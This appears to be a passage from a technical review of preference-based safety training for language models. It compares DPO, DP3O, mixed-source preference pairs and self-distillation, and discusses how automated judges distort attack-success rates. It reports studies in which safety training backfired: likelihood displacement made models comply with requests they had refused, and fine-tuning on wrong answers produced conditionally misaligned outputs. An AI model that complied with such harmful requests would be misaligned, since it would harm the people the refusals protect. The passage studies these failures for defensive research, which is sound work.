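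Zhang and colleagues suggest that the implicit model fits its labels too flexibly. To test this, they replaced the training labels with random ones and trained both kinds of model using the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia. The explicit model's training loss stayed near the level of random guessing, while the implicit model's fell almost to zero, which means it had memorised the random labels. The implicit model's loss on correctly labelled pairs also rose.

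They attribute the difference to the output layer, which has about 2,000 parameters in the explicit model and 103 million in the implicit one. Training usually changes the rest of the network too. If it did here, those counts exaggerate the contrast, because the more than a billion other parameters in either model could easily memorise a few thousand labels. The test probably shows which model memorises sooner, rather than which one is able to memorise the labels. It also made three passes over the data at ten times the learning rate of the main DPO runs. The models from those runs were trained for only one pass and must have memorised much less.

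### DP3O: old responses with soft labels

If the explicit model is better at judging, its judgements might improve training on the old pairs themselves. Zhang and colleagues' method, DP3O, does this in three steps:

1. Train an explicit preference model on the old pairs.
2. Use it to compute, for each pair, the probability $\hat p$ that the chosen response really is the better one.
3. Train the policy on the same pairs, with a target that mixes this probability with the recorded label.

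The target and the loss for one pair are

$$q = \alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\hat p, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{DP3O}} = -\,q\log p_\theta - (1-q)\log(1-p_\theta)$$

where $p_\theta=\sigma(\beta(h_w-h_l))$ is the policy's own preference probability. With $\alpha$ at 1, this is ordinary DPO. With $\alpha$ at 0, the recorded label affects only the training of the explicit model.

If $\alpha$ is 0.5 and the explicit model gives the chosen response a 70% chance of being better, the target is 0.85. If that chance is only 20%, the target is 0.6. With $\alpha$ at 0, the second target would be 0.2, and the policy would learn to prefer the response marked as rejected. The loss is the same as in conservative DPO, except that each pair has its own estimate of how doubtful its label is.

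Their theoretical case for DP3O is a trade-off between variance and bias. Let $R(\pi)$ be the policy's expected loss under the true preference probabilities $p^*$, and $\hat R(\pi)$ its DP3O loss on the $n$ training pairs. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R(\pi) \le \hat R(\pi) + O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\hat V\,\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{\ln|\Pi|}{n}\right) + O\big((1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\hat p-p^*\rVert\big)$$

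Here $\hat V$ measures how much the loss varies from pair to pair, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies that training could reach. The middle term accounts for chance variation in the sample. If 70% of labellers would choose one response, a single recorded label is wrong 30% of the time, whereas a soft label is always 0.7. Zhang and colleagues prove that true soft labels never give a higher variance than recorded ones. The last term is the error due to an imperfect explicit model. It is zero for ordinary DPO, and more pairs reduce it only if they make the explicit model more accurate.

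The bound has two limitations. It treats the explicit model as fixed, although that model learned from the same pairs. It also applies to loss on pairs like the existing ones, not to the quality of the policy's responses, and Tang and colleagues found that accuracy on existing pairs is a poor predictor of that quality.

### How much of the gap DP3O closes

The table shows results for the larger Pythia model. The win rate is the average of two comparisons by the golden reward model, one against the starting model's responses and one against the dataset's chosen responses. Iterative DPO ran for three rounds, each on a third of the prompts, and used the best and worst of eight new responses.

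| Method | Responses | Labels | Win rate | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Old | Recorded | 63.3% | 0.92 hours |
| DP3O | Old | Soft, explicit model | 68.0% | 1.55 hours |
| Iterative DPO | New | Implicit reward | 66.8% | – |
| Iterative DPO | New | Explicit model | 72.7% | 2.67 hours |
| Iterative DP3O | New | Soft, explicit model | 74.3% | – |

DP3O closes half the gap between DPO and iterative DPO and takes 42% less time than iterative DPO. Deng and colleagues' re-ranking closed a similar share of the gap on Llama-2-7B. Zhang and colleagues describe DP3O's performance as comparable to iterative DPO's, which overstates the result. DP3O closes about 70% of the gap when compared against the starting model, but only 40% when compared against the dataset's chosen responses. It closes only about a third of the gap in average reward.

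The rows with new responses are the best evidence on whether online sampling helps through new responses or through a separate reward model. New responses with implicit labels beat DPO by 3.5 points without an explicit reward model. Replacing the implicit labels with explicit ones added another 5.9 points. With soft labels from the explicit model, moving from old responses to new ones added 6.3 points. So new responses and the separate reward model each seem to explain part of the improvement.

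Some of the improvement may come from clearer contrasts within pairs rather than from new text, because each new pair is the best and worst of eight responses, while each old pair comes from only two.

The gains from DP3O were smaller on larger models. Mistral-7B trained on UltraFeedback with DP3O had a length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate of 17.6%, compared with 15.1% with DPO. For Llama-3-8B, the win rates were 19.3% with DP3O and 18.2% with DPO.

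### When the labels are wrong

Zhang and colleagues then swapped the labels of some pairs at random. With 30% swapped, DP3O had an average win rate of 59.6%, compared with 54.4% for iterative DPO and 49.1% for DPO. With 45% swapped, DP3O fell to 39.9% and iterative DPO fell to 11.3%.

Noise makes an explicit reward model less certain, and DP3O passes that uncertainty on to the policy. If labellers would choose a response 90% of the time, swapping 30% of labels lowers this to 66%, so a well-fitted reward model still gives the policy a target that favours the right response, but less strongly. Iterative DPO discards the uncertainty by picking the two responses with the largest difference in score, which is often where the reward model is most mistaken, and treating their order as certain. The next round then samples from a policy that has already learned those mistakes. At 45% noise, the final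 policy beat the starting model only 17% of the time, so training had made it worse.

Real safety labels are noisy, but probably less noisy than the labels with 30% swapped. Before swapping, the golden model's random labels already disagreed with its own ranking about 30% of the time. Two labellers with that error rate would agree on roughly 58% of pairs, close to the 61% and 63% agreement reported for BeaverTails and HH-RLHF. Swapping another 30% of the labels would lower agreement to about 51%. Existing safety datasets therefore look more like the condition without added noise, in which iterative DPO performed better.

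### Distilling the reward itself

DP3O builds on earlier work by Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*. Their method trains the policy to reproduce the difference between an explicit model's scores for two responses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)-\beta(h_1-h_2)\big)^2\Big]$$

The loss proposed by Fisch and colleagues gives every pair a finite target, which ordinary DPO lacks when each pair has only one label. They prove that this loss leads to the same policy as RLHF, without sampling during training, if every possible response can appear in the pairs. The pairs need no human labels, so a developer could add responses from any source. But with only the old responses, this method has the same coverage problem as DPO.

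Distillation helped most when the labels were biased. Fisch and colleagues built summary datasets in which the longer response won between 20% and 80% of the time, then tested the policies with a reward model that tended to favour length. When longer responses won half the time or less, distillation clearly beat DPO, and the best results came from using five reward models trained on subsets with different length biases. A developer could try the same approach on an old dataset whose safe answers are mostly short refusals, but would first have to suspect a length bias.

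On Anthropic's helpfulness data, with no added bias, distillation did only slightly better than DPO. DPO beat the starting model 64.2% of the time, compared with 65.6% for distillation from one reward model and 65.8% for distillation from several. Zhang and colleagues also found a small gain from distilling a single reward model, from 63.3% to 64.6%, well below DP3O's 68.0%.

The squared loss may explain part of that difference. Suppose the reward model scores two responses 6 points apart and the policy's implicit rewards differ by 4 in the same direction. These gaps correspond to similar probabilities that the higher-scored response is better, 99.8% and 98.2%. But the squared error is the same as for a pair with gaps of 2 and 0, where the probabilities are 88% and 50%. DP3O compares probabilities, so it puts much more weight on the second pair.

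### Is judging easier than writing?

Swamy and colleagues argue that a separate reward model helps because judging a response is often simpler than writing one. Recognising that an answer explains how to force a lock takes a fairly simple rule, while writing a good reply to every dangerous request takes much more. If simple rules take fewer examples to learn, the reward model can learn a good one from the existing preference pairs. Policy training then has to search only among policies that are best under some simple rule, whereas DPO has to search among all policies, so learning becomes easier even though the reward model adds no new information.

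If this theory is right, the gap between online and offline DPO should vanish when judging a summary is as hard as writing one. In a test with two-word summaries, online DPO gained only about one point over offline DPO. It gained nothing when the reward was ROUGE-L, which counts words shared with a human-written summary. A perfect judge would need to know that summary, and could therefore write a perfect answer by copying it.

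These results fit the theory, but the test with two-word summaries also fits the idea that new responses matter. Far fewer two-word summaries are possible than long ones, so the old pairs cover them much better and new samples add less.

Another of their tests gives more direct evidence that new responses matter. They labelled pairs of responses from the starting model with GPT-4o and trained a reward model on them. Labelling more of the starting model's responses with this reward model did not improve on ordinary DPO, but labelling responses from the DPO-trained policy did. An explicit reward model was therefore not enough by itself in this test. DP3O's gain on old responses may be larger because it uses soft labels, or because the golden model's labels were noisier than GPT-4o's and left more noise to average out.

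*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) disputes the idea that implicit rewards are worse than explicit ones because the model must also learn to write. The researchers prove that an implicit reward can rank every correct answer above every incorrect one while the model's chance of writing a correct answer rises by no more than a constant factor. They also trained Pythia-1B to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. The implicit reward model judged 99.3% of test pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for the explicit one, but it couldn't produce a single correct route.

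Their explanation is that implicit rewards depend too much on exact wording. When training makes one word more likely, it makes the alternatives to that word less likely. A model that learns to write "I can't help with that" may therefore become less likely to write "I won't assist with this", even though the two mean the same thing. The explicit reward model scores a hidden state, which depends more on meaning.

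In a simple test, Razin and colleagues trained an explicit and an implicit reward model to prefer four statements of agreement to four of disagreement. Both ranked the original statements perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit model's accuracy stayed at 100%, while the implicit model's fell to about 2%, meaning it almost always preferred the wrong answer. They also trained explicit and implicit versions of six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback. The explicit versions were usually more accurate on paraphrased and translated responses, but the implicit versions did as well or better on maths and code.

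This matters for old safety data because a new model may refuse for the same reasons as Alpaca but in quite different words. It may also explain why an explicit reward model and new responses work better together. DP3O improves the labels on Alpaca's responses, but the policy still learns from Alpaca's wording. If the policy writes new responses, the explicit reward model can score the policy's own wording by the same criteria.

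### An experiment on safety data

Zhang and colleagues included harmlessness comparisons in their data but measured a single overall reward. To separate the two explanations for safety specifically, one could start with a current model unrelated to Alpaca and train both an explicit reward model and a DPO policy on PKU-SafeRLHF. Four further runs would then test each combination of old or new responses with explicit or implicit labels. All four should use the same prompts, number of pairs, training steps and soft-label loss. Each new pair should contain two random responses instead of the best and worst of eight, so that greater contrast within the new pairs doesn't affect the results.

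Developers could skip the sampling if explicit labels worked as well on old responses as on new ones, and they could skip the separate reward model if new responses worked equally well with either kind of label. A fifth run should have people label the new responses, because both reward models were trained only on the old pairs. Both may miss harmful behavior in the new model that never appeared in those pairs, and only the fifth run would show how much that hurts the results.

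The final judge should not be trained on PKU-SafeRLHF, because a judge trained on that data could share the reward models' mistakes. The tests should measure over-refusal as well, and they would need to be larger than usual. Each run would need about 1,500 harmful prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in attack success from 5% to 3%.

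## Is safety training more sensitive to the source of its data?

Most experiments on mixing data measured chat quality, where responses from other models often did no harm and sometimes helped. In *More is Less*, Wang and colleagues argue that safety training is more sensitive to the source of its data. When they changed the source of the responses in their preference pairs, general test scores hardly changed, but attack success rates shifted by tens of percentage points.

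### Seven ways to build a pair

The experiments used six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Wang and colleagues first fine-tuned each model on 50,000 examples from UltraFeedback and 50,000 from PKU-SafeRLHF. They then built preference pairs for 10,000 PKU-SafeRLHF prompts in seven ways and trained each model on each set with three passes of DPO. The table shows attack success rates on 100 AdvBench requests, as judged by GPT-4o.

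| Chosen response | Rejected response | Llama-2-7B | Range, other five models | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the model's own | Worst of the model's own | 10% | 1–29% | 14.3% |
| Best from 11 models | Worst from the same 11 | 25% | 4–39% | 22.2% |
| Original dataset, labelled by people | Original dataset, labelled by people | 22% | 4–41% | 25.7% |
| Best from the six models | Worst from the same six | 39% | 3–45% | 28.3% |
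| GPT-4o's | The model's own | 53% | 30–66% | 53.8% |
| A larger open model's | The model's own | 47% | 33–69% | 54.8% |
| Original dataset's chosen response | The model's own | 51% | 31–69% | 56.5% |

Training on the model's own responses gave the lowest rate for all six models. The test had only 100 requests, so some of the differences could be due to chance, such as Qwen2-7B's 27% with its own responses and 35% with the human-labelled pairs. A second set of runs with HH-RLHF prompts led to the same conclusion, but a simpler keyword-based measure ranks the methods differently.

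A reward model picked the best and worst responses for the own-response, six-model and 11-model sets, so differences among those three mostly come from where the responses came from. The human-labelled pairs also differ in how they were selected. People chose between two responses, whereas the reward model chose from several, which usually gives a clearer contrast. Distribution shift may therefore account for only part of the 11-point gap between the human-labelled pairs and the model's own. Deng and colleagues found a similar-sized gap on Llama-2-7B between DPO on existing pairs and online DPO.

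The three methods that paired the model's own response with one from another source did far worse than the rest. Their average attack success rate was about 30 points higher than with human-labelled pairs, in which neither response came from the model in training. This suggests that distance from the current policy is not the main problem, since half of each mixed pair is on-policy. The human-labelled pairs did have an advantage, because the models had already been fine-tuned on the same dataset. A developer who skips that step might get worse results from them.

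Pairing responses from two different writers doesn't seem to be harmful in itself. The sets built from six or 11 models' responses did about as well as the human-labelled pairs, and every pair in them also had two writers if each model contributed one response per prompt. But in those sets, any model could supply either the chosen or the rejected response. In the three worst methods, the model's own response was always the rejected one, so a policy could get every label right just by recognising its own writing.

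The published results don't include attack success rates from before DPO, so it is unclear whether the mixed pairs made the models less safe or just failed to make them safer.

### Do general skills depend less on the source?

For the general tests, Wang and colleagues built pairs in the same ways from 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts and trained the models on those instead. They averaged scores on five benchmarks of knowledge, common sense and truthfulness. For each model, the average scores from the best and worst data sources differed by at most two percentage points.

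This is weak evidence that safety is a special case. The benchmarks mostly test knowledge the model gained long before preference training, so the choice of preference data probably doesn't change the scores much. Tests of written answers are more sensitive to that choice, as the large gap between offline and online DPO in Lanchantin and colleagues' chat experiments showed. A fair comparison would have to judge written answers to both harmless and harmful prompts.

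There were also larger changes on individual benchmarks than the averages show. Mistral-7B-v0.3 scored 47% on MMLU after training on the original UltraFeedback pairs, but 37% after training on pairs that combined GPT-4o's responses with Mistral's own. Its TruthfulQA score rose from 39% to 50%, which offset the loss in the average. Mixed pairs thus affected general behaviour, at least in this model.

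### What a model may learn from mixed pairs

Wang and colleagues think that mixed pairs teach the model to tell two writers apart instead of telling safe answers from harmful ones. To test this, they trained a linear classifier to separate chosen responses from rejected ones. It separated them almost perfectly when GPT-4o had written the chosen responses and the model had written the rejected ones, but its scores for the two groups overlapped when the model had written both.

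The DPO loss showed a similar contrast, falling almost to zero within the first few training steps on the GPT-4o pairs but declining slowly on the model's own pairs. Once a pair's loss is close to zero, the pair has almost no further effect on training. At a loss of 0.01, for example, its weight in the gradient is about a fiftieth of its starting value. If style alone can bring the loss that low, training does little to teach the model about harm.

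Across all the models and datasets, attack success was highest when the classifier could most easily separate the chosen responses from the rejected ones, and lowest when separating them was moderately difficult. It rose again when the two were very hard to tell apart, perhaps because the labels then carried little information about safety.

Wang and colleagues tried to find out which difference in style was responsible, using the pairs that combined the dataset's chosen responses with the model's own. Attack success with these pairs was 51%. The model's own responses were much longer, but matching the average lengths still gave 49%. Removing stray speaker labels, list symbols and similar formatting gave 60%, and keeping only pairs in which GPT-4 rated both responses equally relevant to the prompt gave 53%. With 100 test requests, chance could explain all of these changes. The 51% matches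 the result for Llama-2-7B, which reached 22% with the human-labelled pairs, so none of the controls brought attack success close to that level.

The experiments don't prove that style is the cause, and the model may be using some other feature of the writing. A more direct test would have a third model paraphrase both responses in every pair. That would remove most of the difference in style and leave the difference in safety.

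The labels could also be the problem. The method assumes that the outside response in a mixed pair is better, so nobody compared the two. If GPT-4o and the model both refuse a dangerous request, training on the pair teaches the model that its own refusal is the worse answer. Training against a refusal can have serious effects, even when the model wrote both responses.

### When training a model to refuse makes it comply

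Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, tried to make two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse dangerous requests more often. Both models already refused most of them. The prompts came from SORRY-Bench, a set of 450 requests that a model should decline. Each model wrote two responses to each prompt, and a judge model labeled each response as a refusal or not. Refusals ranked above other responses, and if both responses were refusals or neither was, the PairRM preference model chose between them.

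One pass of DPO on these pairs lowered Llama's refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusal rates fell by similar amounts on prompts kept out of training. In one case, Llama had twice declined to write an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme, but wrote it after training.

Distribution shift can't explain this result. The models wrote all the responses themselves, and training on the roughly 370 pairs took only about a dozen updates, so the data were still fairly fresh at the end. But the researchers used the highest learning rate at which training was stable, ten times the one Wang and colleagues used for DPO, which probably made the effect larger.

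The cause was likelihood displacement, in which DPO made even the chosen responses less likely. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so training lowered the probability of one refusal relative to a very similar one, and some of the lost probability went to harmful answers.

For example, suppose each response has two features, firmness and friendliness, and training can change only the weight on each feature.

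| Response | Firmness | Friendliness | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly refusal (chosen) | 2 | 1 | 45% | 33% |
| Blunt refusal (rejected) | 3 | 0 | 45% | 12% |
| Harmful answer (not in the pair) | 0 | 3 | 10% | 55% |

The chosen refusal is less firm and more friendly than the rejected one, so DPO lowers the weight on firmness and raises the weight on friendliness. If each weight changes by 0.5, the chosen refusal's score falls by 0.5 and the rejected refusal's by 1.5, while the harmful answer's score rises by 1.5. The chosen refusal is now 2.7 times as likely as the rejected one, and with $\beta$ at 0.1 the DPO loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.64. The lower loss suggests that training is working, but the model now refuses only 45% of the time instead of 90%.

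Razin and colleagues also saw this effect with a single prompt and one-word answers. They trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to answer "No" rather than "Never" when asked whether it would say a given statement. After five updates, the probability of "Yes" rose by about 40 percentage points on average. By 25 updates, most of the probability had moved to a lower-case "no", so the reversal was temporary here.

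### Filtering out pairs that are too similar

To predict which pairs will cause displacement, Razin and colleagues derived the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. It uses the hidden states that the model computes as it reads each response. Let $H_w$ be the sum of these hidden states over the tokens of the chosen response, and $H_l$ the same sum for the rejected one. The score is

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

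The first term is the inner product, which multiplies matching entries and adds the results. It is large when the hidden states of the two responses point in similar directions. The second term is the inner product of $H_w$ with itself. A high score means the responses are similar by this measure and the chosen one is likely to lose probability.

If the two features in the example stand in for the hidden states, the pair of refusals scores (2×3 + 1×0) − (2² + 1²) = 1. A pair with the friendly refusal chosen and the harmful answer rejected scores (2×0 + 1×3) − 5 = −2. In this simple model, training on a pair lowers the chosen response's score if the pair's score is positive and raises it if the pair's score is negative.

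The formula is an approximation for real models because its derivation assumes training can adjust each hidden state freely and replaces many coefficients, most of them positive, with 1. It still predicted well on UltraFeedback. When the researchers trained on groups of 512 pairs with different CHES scores, the chosen responses lost more probability in the groups with higher scores. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict this loss.

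For the safety data, they used a version of the score with averages in place of sums, because long rejected responses otherwise tend to score high. They kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, about 18 pairs. DPO on these pairs raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but refusal rates dropped again beyond that. Pairs with two refusals or two harmful answers tended to have the highest scores, and training on either type alone made the models refuse less.

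Even on the filtered pairs, the average log-probability of the chosen responses under Llama fell by 28, compared with 48 on the full set. Since the model refused more often, much of the lost probability probably went to other refusals. The effect of such a fall on safety therefore depends on which responses become more likely instead.

The filter suits a developer with an old dataset because it needs only one pass over the existing pairs and no new responses. Its performance on a dataset like PKU-SafeRLHF is still unknown, because the safety test used the models' own pairs. SafeDPO applies a cruder version of the same idea by dropping pairs with two unsafe responses, but it keeps pairs with two safe ones, which could cause the problem that Razin and colleagues describe.

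In the same study, the researchers also trained on human-labelled pairs written by a variety of other models, with one refusal and one harmful answer in each pair. Training on these pairs made the chosen responses more likely and did not lower the refusal rates. So in this experiment, off-policy pairs with a clear difference in safety did better than unfiltered on-policy pairs without a clear difference.

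This seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' finding that a model's own responses work best, but they paired the best and worst of several responses, and their models had less safety training. If a model answers a request harmfully 10% of the time, eight samples include both a safe and a harmful response 57% of the time, compared with 18% for two samples. Fresh pairs are therefore more useful when a developer draws several responses and checks that the two they keep differ in safety.

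### Learning from the model's own text without pairs

Some recent methods train on the model's own text without using preference pairs. In on-policy self-distillation, one copy of the model, the student, receives only the user's request and writes a response. A second copy, the teacher, also receives instructions on how to behave safely, and computes its own next-token probabilities at every point in the student's response. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, so that the student behaves as if it had received the instructions.

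Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyAlign*, use this method to teach a model a written set of safety rules:

1. A strong language model reads the rules and writes requests that would break them.
2. The model in training answers each request twice, once with the rules in view and once without. The method keeps the requests for which the two answers differ most.
3. The student answers these requests without the rules, and training minimises the difference between its probabilities and the teacher's.

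If $C$ stands for the rules and $\pi_T$ for the teacher, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_T(\cdot\mid x,C,y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

To choose requests in step 2, the method scores each one by the student's average log-probability per token on its own answer, minus the same average on the answer written with the rules in view. If the student gives a typical token a probability of 0.8 in its own answer and 0.3 in the other, the request scores about 0.98. If the second probability is 0.75, the score is only about 0.06, and the model has little to learn from the rules about that request.

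The table compares this method with ordinary fine-tuning on safe answers written by the strong model. Each cell gives the average attack success rate on four tests, followed by the share of harmless XSTest requests that the model did not fully answer.

| Training | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.3% / 8.0% | 31.5% / 5.6% | 23.9% / 3.6% |
| Fine-tuning on the strong model's answers | 5.6% / 26.8% | 8.0% / 18.4% | 3.7% / 20.0% |
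| PolicyAlign | 4.7% / 10.0% | 7.0% / 11.2% | 3.0% / 9.6% |

Fine-tuning on another model's answers gave almost as much protection against attacks as PolicyAlign, but it made the models refuse many more harmless requests and lowered their average scores on knowledge, science and maths by three to six points. PolicyAlign left those scores about the same or slightly higher. In a version of the experiment with rules for financial advice, Qwen2.5-7B fully answered 99.9% of harmless requests before training, 85.6% after fine-tuning and 99.3% after PolicyAlign.

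PolicyAlign's small advantage in safety also depended on how it chose the requests. When random requests replaced the selected ones, the attack success rate on WildJailbreak, a set of jailbreak prompts, rose from 12.4% to 25.9%. Off-policy fine-tuning on the strong model's answers gave 13.7%, so it protected the model better than on-policy training with random requests.

In *EOPSA*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) applied self-distillation to models that reason at length before answering, and found two weaknesses. Once the student has written a long harmful passage, the teacher often continues it instead of switching to a refusal, so its guidance becomes unreliable. The teacher's extra instructions also change its style. About 8% of tokens accounted for 80% of the difference between teacher and student, but 71% of those tokens were unrelated to safety.

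EOPSA therefore limits the length of the student's responses. It regularly checks how often the teacher can still rescue a response after 128, 256 or 1,024 tokens, and trains at the longest length where the teacher succeeds at least 75% of the time. In the reported run, this length rose from 128 to 1,024 tokens after 50 updates. EOPSA also trains only on tokens where the teacher's preferred word signals a shift to caution or refusal, such as "Wait", "check" or "illegal". For Qwen3-1.7B, that left about seven tokens per response, compared with 654 for ordinary self-distillation.

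The next table shows the share of harmful requests that got past the model's defences, followed by the share of harmless requests it refused. STAR-1 fine-tunes on safe answers from stronger outside models, while ThinkSafe fine-tunes on answers the model generated before training.

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6% / 0.2% | 28.6% / 1.2% | 54.8% / 1.4% |
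| STAR-1 | 11.7% / 22.8% | 7.3% / 13.2% | 8.0% / 29.2% |
| ThinkSafe | 20.5% / 2.6% | 7.0% / 2.8% | 29.6% / 4.2% |
| Ordinary self-distillation | 16.5% / 6.8% | 5.8% / 4.0% | 24.4% / 5.4% |
| EOPSA | 8.9% / 6.2% | 1.9% / 6.2% | 3.9% / 14.6% |

STAR-1, the only method here that trains on outside answers, protected two of the three models better than ordinary self-distillation. As in the PolicyAlign experiments, the main drawback of outside answers was over-refusal. ThinkSafe, which trains on the model's own text but samples nothing new during training, had the lowest over-refusal among the trained models. This suggests that a model's own text helps prevent over-refusal even when it is no longer fresh. The methods differ in other ways, including their training prompts, so the source of the text may not explain the whole difference.

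The gains in EOPSA came mostly from ignoring differences in style. On Qwen3-1.7B, choosing tokens lowered the harmful rate from 16.5% to 10.8%, while limiting length alone lowered it to 13.9%. This lends some support to Wang and colleagues' suspicion that style can distract a model from safety. It also shows that two copies of the same model can differ in style if they have different instructions.

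Training a model on its own text may also limit the damage from bad data, though not reliably. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned models to answer trivia questions wrongly under a system prompt that asked for wrong answers. They then asked the models unrelated questions under the same prompt. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time after training on its own wrong answers, and 21.6% after training on wrong answers from Qwen3-32B. In a second version of the test, on-policy text also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B.

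### Which kinds of mismatch harm safety?

In these experiments, the difference between the two responses in a pair affected safety more than their distance from the current policy. Pairs whose label could be inferred from who wrote each response produced the highest attack success rates, and pairs with no real difference in safety made models comply with requests they had previously refused. Models trained only on text from other models still became much safer, but they were usually either less safe than models trained on well-chosen text of their own or more prone to over-refusal.

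The responses in a preference pair should differ in safety and in as little else as possible. This reconciles the two main studies, in which Razin and colleagues recommend pairs with clearly distinct responses and Wang and colleagues found that pairs can be too easy to tell apart. A linear classifier can't check on its own whether a pair differs in the right way. It might separate the two responses because one is a refusal, which is what the model should learn, or because GPT-4o wrote one of them.

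Harmful answers from an old dataset could still be useful for training a model that rarely writes its own. But if a developer pairs them with the model's own refusals, the model can again tell which response is preferred by who wrote it, without judging whether it is safe. Wang and colleagues tested only the reverse, with the model's own responses always rejected, so the size of the risk is unknown. It seems safer to keep the old pairs intact, especially in a dataset like PKU-SafeRLHF, where the same few models wrote both the safe and the harmful answers.

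## Do the tests show that a model is safer?

A model's safety score depends partly on the judge, the test prompts and the number of attempts. Changing any of these can move the score by more than the usual gap between models trained on old responses and models trained on fresh ones.

### Two judges, two results

Deng and colleagues had Llama Guard 2 and MD-Judge rate the same answers. On Anthropic's red-team prompts, Llama Guard 2 marked 32.5% of the untrained Llama-2-7B's answers as unsafe, and MD-Judge marked 56.6%. But on Do-Not-Answer, another set of harmful prompts, MD-Judge marked fewer answers as unsafe than Llama Guard 2 did (22.2% compared with 31.9%).

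The choice of judge also changes the paper's main comparison. The table averages each judge's unsafe rates for Llama-2-7B over the three prompt sets.

| Training | Llama Guard 2 | MD-Judge |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on existing pairs | 24.3% | 27.3% |
| Re-ranking | 19.0% | 23.7% |
| Online DPO | 9.7% | 24.5% |

Re-ranking achieved just over a third of online DPO's improvement when scored by Llama Guard 2, but did slightly better than online DPO when scored by MD-Judge. The overall figure of one half is an average of these two very different results.

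The judges' definitions of harm partly differ. Among the paper's sample answers, their verdicts differ only on insults aimed at people with many children. MD-Judge classed these as toxic, but Llama Guard 2 did not flag them, perhaps because ordinary rudeness fits none of its eleven hazard categories.

Newer judge models also give different results. *MUSE* (2026), a paper on a safety-testing platform, gave GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 identical instructions and 190 turns from longer conversations. They agreed on 83.7% of the turns, but GPT-4o labeled 12.1% as compliance with a harmful request, while GPT-5.2 labeled only 4.7% that way. GPT-4o was also the judge in *More is Less*, so the attack success rates there may be too high. That would not change the ranking of the methods if GPT-4o overestimated all their rates equally.

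A judge model's accuracy also depends on the type of harm. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that language models were generally poor at recognising unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better with explicit content such as violence. *ShallowDefend* (2026) found only moderate correlations between judges and therefore reports results from several.

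### When judges make mistakes

Using several judges helps less if they make the same mistakes. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labelled 6,642 answers that one automatic judge had flagged as harmful, and considered only 22% of them harmful. The researchers then tested four other judges on a subset in which half the answers were harmful. These judges did little better than guessing, and one was right only 45% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B's answers to plain requests. When all the other judges were wrong about an answer, the remaining one was right as little as 17% of the time.

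These cases were unusually hard because the first judge had already flagged every answer as harmful, rightly or wrongly. Plain refusals, which are easy to classify, were mostly absent. The study therefore doesn't measure the judges' accuracy on a typical test or show how many harmful answers the first judge missed.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, explain how such mistakes can create a difference between two equally unsafe models. Let $\alpha$ be the true share of harmful answers. TPR is the share of harmful answers that the judge flags, and FPR is the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake. The measured attack success rate is then, on average,

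$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

In their example, two models each give harmful answers half the time, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. For the first model, the judge flags 76% of harmful answers and 16% of harmless ones, so the measured rate of harmful answers is 46%. For the second, it flags 90% of harmful answers and 30% of harmless ones, so the measured rate is 60%, a 14-point gap that comes entirely from the judge.

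This could easily happen in a comparison of training data, because preference training changes how a model writes. If a judge recognises short refusals more reliably than long, hedged ones, a method that produces short refusals will look safer. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend measuring the judge's error rates separately for each system. For preference training, people would need to label a sample of answers from each trained model.

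Using the same judge for training and testing adds another risk. In *ThinkSafe*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) had reasoning models write safe answers before training, kept the answers that Llama Guard 3 accepted, and then used it again to measure harm. If the judge misses some kind of harmful answer, such answers can enter the training data and go unnoticed in the test.

### What counts as a successful attack

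Wang and colleagues report both the share of answers that GPT-4o scored 5 out of 5 for harm and a keyword rate, which is the share of answers without stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". The two measures lead to different conclusions.

| Training pairs | Mistral-7B-v0.3, GPT-4o | Mistral-7B-v0.3, keywords | Six models, GPT-4o | Six models, keywords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own responses | 3% | 68% | 14% | 54% |
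| Best and worst from 11 models | 5% | 12% | 22% | 36% |
| Original pairs, labelled by people | 25% | 75% | 26% | 74% |
| GPT-4o's response and the model's own | 52% | 82% | 54% | 77% |

When measured by keywords, the pairs from 11 models did better than the model's own responses for five of the six models, and equally well for the sixth. The finding that a model's own responses work best therefore depends on the measure. The finding that the three methods that always rejected the model's own response did worst on average is more reliable, because it held for both measures.

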